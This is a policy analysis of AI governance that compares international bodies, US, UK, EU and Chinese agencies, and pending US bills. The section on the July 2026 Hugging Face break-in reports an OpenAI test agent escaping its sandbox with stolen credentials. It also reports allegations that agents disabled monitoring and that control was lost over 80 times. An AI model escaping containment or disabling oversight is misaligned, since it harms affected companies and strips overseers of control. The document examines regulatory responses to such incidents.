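"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" argues that a single international body could be slow to act. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the round of trade talks that began in 1986 with many more countries took 91 months. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, nothing else is in place. Strict rules might keep out the countries with the most advanced AI, and loose rules would achieve little. The paper concludes that a well-designed central body could help but that a badly designed one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because governments would find it hard to replace. It recommends watching for conflicts and gaps before deciding whether to centralise.

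Later writers have mostly asked narrower questions. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues separate the jobs an institution might do, such as building scientific agreement, setting and monitoring standards, widening access and conducting joint safety research. These jobs need different members, so one organisation might do some of them badly. In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues argue that rivalry between great powers makes a strong central body unlikely, and that governments should strengthen and coordinate existing bodies. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026), Schiff warns that arguments about centralisation can stand in for other political disagreements, and that preferences about it swing back and forth.

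Experience since 2020 partly supports each side. When the Paris summit played down catastrophic risk, the UN panel could still take it up, which would have been harder if one body had controlled the whole agenda. But among the bodies in the table, only the Council of Europe has a treaty that gives an injured person a legal remedy, and none can inspect a developer. Duplication is also a problem within the UN, where, Oweke writes, agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations.

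The most ambitious proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that a similar agency should inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability. The IAEA's inspectors compare a country's declarations with what they find at its nuclear sites, and its board can refer a breach to the Security Council.

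The comparison with nuclear inspections works best for the inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the largest AI models need thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. The comparison is weaker for the finished product, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, and inspectors could not judge its abilities without testing it. An AI agency would also have to begin by inspecting the United States and China, whereas the nuclear powers mostly agreed to inspections of other countries. The IAEA got stronger inspection powers only in the 1990s, after investigators discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

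A UN advisory group considered an international AI agency in 2024 and did not recommend creating one at that stage, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. It instead proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which required much less of governments.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a different kind of central body, a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. China presented it as a way to share technology and help developing countries, which suits a government that was absent when the OECD wrote its principles. Drezner's theory predicts such a move, since a rising power that dislikes the existing forums can build its own. The proposal does not show that the first institution's rules have lost influence, because China accepted the G20 principles in 2019 and has not needed to renounce them.

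### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI. The government's AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve purposes such as medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it.

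In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham gives timing as the main reason for using the G20, because he expects governments to face the decisive choices during Britain's presidency. He also says that the AI companies he consulted had become worried themselves. Another advantage, which he does not spell out, is that the G20 includes both China and the United States, which denies that the UN has authority over AI. Most of the countries that the UN Dialogue was meant to include are not members, although the African Union has a seat.

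The G20 has no permanent staff, works by consensus and takes its priorities from a different country each year. In September 2026, under the American presidency, the US Commerce Department used it to present *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a pledge with a blank space for the signatory's name. Signatories voluntarily promise to invest in training workers for an AI economy. The text does not mention catastrophic risk. Burnham is therefore asking the same group to turn from worker training to catastrophic risk within 15 months, and any member can refuse.

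Britain's proposal brings in a new kind of evidence. The OECD collects governments' policies and the UN panel reviews published research, but the AI Security Institute tests models itself. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. He suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies' laboratories. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, doubted that companies would co-operate, and said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

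G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. A compact agreed there would be a political promise, so experts would get into a laboratory only if the company or its own government let them in. Most of the leading developers are American. Britain could require access by law from companies that operate there, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before its own AI law.

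## AI in national agencies and the EU

National governments and the EU can fine AI developers and keep models off the market, unlike the international bodies that discuss AI. The United States began its work on AI through its Commerce Department, Britain through a team of testers in a science ministry, the EU through product-safety law, and China through its internet regulator.

### One American centre, three names

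The first American rules aimed at advanced AI restricted the sale of chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau began requiring licences, which it expected to refuse, for selling China the most powerful processors used to train AI models. It defined those processors by technical performance, much as the missile regime had defined drones by range and payload. The chipmaker Nvidia designed slower versions that fell just below the limits, and the bureau tightened the limits a year later. The controls serve a security purpose, but the department that runs them also promotes American sales. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a fairly advanced chip to China if the government received a quarter of the proceeds.

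In November 2023 the same department set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST works on measurement, from atomic time to the strength of encryption. It cannot license products or punish companies, so the institute relied on agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release.

The Trump administration kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Testing continued, and according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and added Google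 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the president officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and looking for hidden flaws in foreign models. The centre cannot stop the release of a model it finds dangerous. Its mandate also requires it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

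Security officials and the White House have taken over some of the work. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computers. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could voluntarily give the government early access for 30 days. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

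In October the president announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. The same month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had not stopped entirely, since NIST lists, under the centre's new name, practices for handling incidents during AI training and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027.

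Starting out at NIST has therefore mainly determined which department the testers belong to. Three years on, they are still in the Commerce Department and still depend on the companies' consent, but decisions about which models matter have moved towards security officials. A change of president and a sharp rise in what models can do to computer networks explain this shift better than anything in NIST's original mandate.

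### Who would license the testers

Congress has been considering whether to give the Commerce Department real powers over AI models. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also gave the centre a large role. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, did not mention the centre and gave nearly all the bill's duties to a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the act creates this official in a single line among its definitions, whereas the earlier draft had authorised 100 million dollars a year and higher pay for technical experts.

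The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation to check whether their precautions are adequate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims now rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by testers they choose.

In October Politico published a rival draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and in December Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act. The July details below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the Anthropic draft with the FRONTIER Act.

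| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft, October | MONITOR Act, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves outside evaluators | A new under secretary of commerce licenses them | Nobody; they register with Commerce and certify themselves | A new regulator in Commerce sets up the system of evaluations |
| Who can block a model | The secretary of commerce, for 45 days provisionally, then for renewable periods of 90 days | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it | The new regulator, which must approve an advanced model before release |
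| When | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | An imminent risk of much the same size | Whenever approval is missing |
| State laws on the same risks | Overridden | Overridden, and states may not suspend a model on these grounds | Stronger state laws remain |

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill lets companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim adds that the court would have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer and its users. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible, but after the criticism the company promised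 to rewrite the language on state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Opinion in Congress has since shifted further. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) found that by December the three leading bills, a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members, all left stronger state laws in place. They suggest that MONITOR's licence would in effect formalise what the administration already does, although the June order had disclaimed any such power. They also report that the Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

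All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. This could be lock-in, since the department already has the testers, the agreements with companies and the export-control staff. It could equally be selection, because companies and many Republicans would choose a department that exists to help business anyway. The definition of a frontier model is somewhat better evidence of an early choice that lasted. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure that President Biden's 2023 executive order used as its reporting threshold. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but California copied the number into a 2025 law, and the House bill uses it too.

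None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that fail to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must start again.

### A British laboratory without powers

Britain's AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. It grew out of a government taskforce and belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said its "focus from the start has been on security". He had a point, because the institute had tested from the beginning whether models could help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology. The renaming narrowed what outsiders could expect of the institute more than it changed the work.

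The institute's evidence comes from experiments. For cyberattacks, it builds imitation company networks and measures how far a model gets without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It got stuck in the IT sections of a separate test that imitates an industrial control system and did not complete it.

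The institute also cautioned that nobody was defending the network and that the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The result is therefore better evidence of what the model can do than of how an attack on a company with watchful defenders would go. Such a report is still far more specific than the intelligence-based accusations that diplomats exchange at the UN.

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone, and it tests unreleased systems with their developers' permission. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. The lack of powers has probably helped the institute to recruit researchers and gain access to models, since companies have less to fear from an adviser than from an inspector. It also leaves developers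 free to ignore the institute's warnings, even if they publicise its praise.

### Product safety in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system much as European law treats a lift or a toy. The manufacturer assesses the product against legal requirements, keeps a technical file, puts a CE mark on it and answers to market inspectors. The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps police assess evidence. The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows an officially recognised standard counts as complying unless someone shows otherwise.

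The AI Act takes the form of a market regulation partly because the EU has broad power to remove obstacles to trade between its members but narrower power to legislate on human rights as such. The Act therefore rests mainly on the treaty article on the single market, with data protection as a second basis. The directive on genetically modified crops also rested on the single-market article. The AI Act would probably have become a market regulation whichever department had drafted it.

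ChatGPT, released in November 2022 in the middle of the negotiations, fitted the product framework badly, because product law regulates things by their intended purpose and a general chatbot can be used for almost anything. Legislators kept the framework and added a chapter on general-purpose models. A new AI Office in the European Commission supervises these models directly. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

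The Act protects fundamental rights in several ways. It bans some practices, including social scoring and most real-time facial recognition by police in public places. Public bodies, banks that score borrowers and some insurers must assess the effect on people's rights before they use a high-risk system. National equality and data-protection authorities can demand a company's files.

If a bank's software wrongly refuses a family a loan, the EU's AI Act lets the family ask the bank to explain the part the software played and complain to a national market authority, but it gives them no compensation. The Commission proposed a directive to make claims for compensation easier, then withdrew it in 2025. A new product-liability law, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not for an unfair refusal. The family's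 best chance of compensation is a claim under the older data-protection law.

The standards were late, and companies complained that they could not comply with unfinished rules. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. The requirements for listed high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. People affected by high-risk uses, such as a family refused a loan, must therefore wait longer for the main safeguards. The timetable for duties on the largest models did not change. The amendments also banned systems made to produce child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent.

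### Filing and content in China

China's science ministry wrote the early plans for AI, but the binding rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees online content. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms created a public register and required companies to file a description of how their systems worked if those systems could shape public opinion. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, issued with six other bodies, also required a security assessment before companies released a chatbot to the public.

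The regulator's field determines what counts as evidence. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". It requires companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also not refuse too many harmless questions. Officials can ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it. They can also order a company to retrain a model, suspend a service or remove it.

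The first draft of the 2023 measures required generated content to be true and accurate and covered more than public services. After comments from companies and other ministries, the final text asked only for effective steps to improve accuracy and excluded models not offered to the Chinese public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged in 2023 that the internet regulator was clearly ahead of its rivals, but its lead might weaken as AI rules moved away from online content.

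The Communist Party's concern with controlling information is much older than the register, so the selection effect explains the choice of regulator well. The choice still left a gap, because a company that tests a powerful agent inside its own laboratory has no chatbot to register, and the content rules do not cover the test.

### One break-in under four systems

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began when an agent escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing it. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

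No federal law specifically required OpenAI to report the break-in. Two months earlier, NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) had defined incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body, but Congress had designated none. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires reports to the state's emergency office, but it counts a loss of control only when someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists loss of control without that condition, so it would have required OpenAI to report. Under that text, the secretary of commerce could have suspended the model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, and a break-in that injured nobody would not have proved such a risk by itself.

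Consumer-protection officials filled the gap. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama followed with a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC must show that a company misled people or caused them substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid. For a first offence, it can usually obtain an order but not a fine.

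California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to change its practices and take the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes an allegation that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details. Much of the state's evidence is OpenAI's own words. The complaint compares the company's safety promises with its later reports that agents had disabled monitoring.

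In Britain the developer would have no duty to report to the AI Security Institute. If the intruder had reached personal data, the victim would have to tell the privacy regulator within 72 hours. The institute could advise ministers and, with the developer's permission, try to reproduce the behaviour on its test networks. Prosecutors would struggle, because British and American hacking laws punish people who intend to enter a system without permission, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend to.

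In the EU the developer itself must report a serious cyberattack involving its model. The code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025 gives it five days to tell the AI Office. The Office can then demand documents and test the model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw the model. The July break-in happened a few weeks before those powers took effect.

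OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not apply, because the law excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, and Alabama's attorney general describes the model as experimental. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside another company's servers had reached the real world, but nobody had planned to test it there, so lawyers could dispute for years whether this counted as real-world testing.

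Chinese regulators would turn first to the owner of the damaged network. Since November 2025, operators have had to report sufficiently serious incidents to the internet regulator within four hours and describe the damage and probable cause. The maker of the faulty software must tell the industry ministry about the flaw within two days. Officials could quickly summon the developer's managers and order changes without proving anything in open court, and the public might never hear of it.

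Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own lawsuit to recover its losses in any of these places. Even the EU's new liability law would not help it, because only individuals can claim under it.

### Four cases for four homes

The strongest reason to have a security agency test AI models is that the evidence is dangerous. A public test showing exactly how a model breaks into networks would also teach criminals to do the same, and intelligence agencies know which networks foreign states are attacking. CAISI accordingly promises to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Critics can reply that companies, scientists and voters cannot check decisions based on classified thresholds. DJI faced the same problem when it contested its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. An agency that wants to use the best models for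 its own attacks also has mixed motives for judging them. Its work does not cover people who are refused a job or a loan by software.

Supporters of placing AI oversight in the Commerce Department value cooperation and uniform rules. NIST calls its centre "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government", and the centre obtained its testing agreements without a statute. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards", in contrast to fifty sets of state rules (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). But the department's main task is to help companies sell, so it would be judging products whose success it promotes. NIH was in a comparable position with the frost experiment and the Wuhan grants. The July summary of the act provided for a yearly outside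 report on the verifiers' independence from the industry, but not on the department's independence.

State attorneys general argue that they can act now under existing laws. They can compel documents and do not need the developer's permission to begin. In a separate June 2026 suit over ChatGPT's effects on its users, Florida said it wanted to "protect the citizens of this State from the dangerous conduct" of OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office). OpenAI's spokesperson said the California suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The objection has some force, because a lawsuit addresses one company's past conduct and may lead others to publish less about their failures. But the federal alternative in July was voluntary disclosure, which the states say left them with very little.

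The EU's AI Act combines market regulation with the language of rights, promising "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". Its defenders can say that a rights law protects people whom the other institutions overlook, whether or not a disaster is likely. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, answered that the exceptions for police, border control and national security remove protection where people need it most. Another weakness, evident in the break-in, is that a rights authority can act only when a system has violated someone's rights. The agent's immediate victim was a company, so unless the intrusion exposed people's data, such an authority would have had no complaint to examine.
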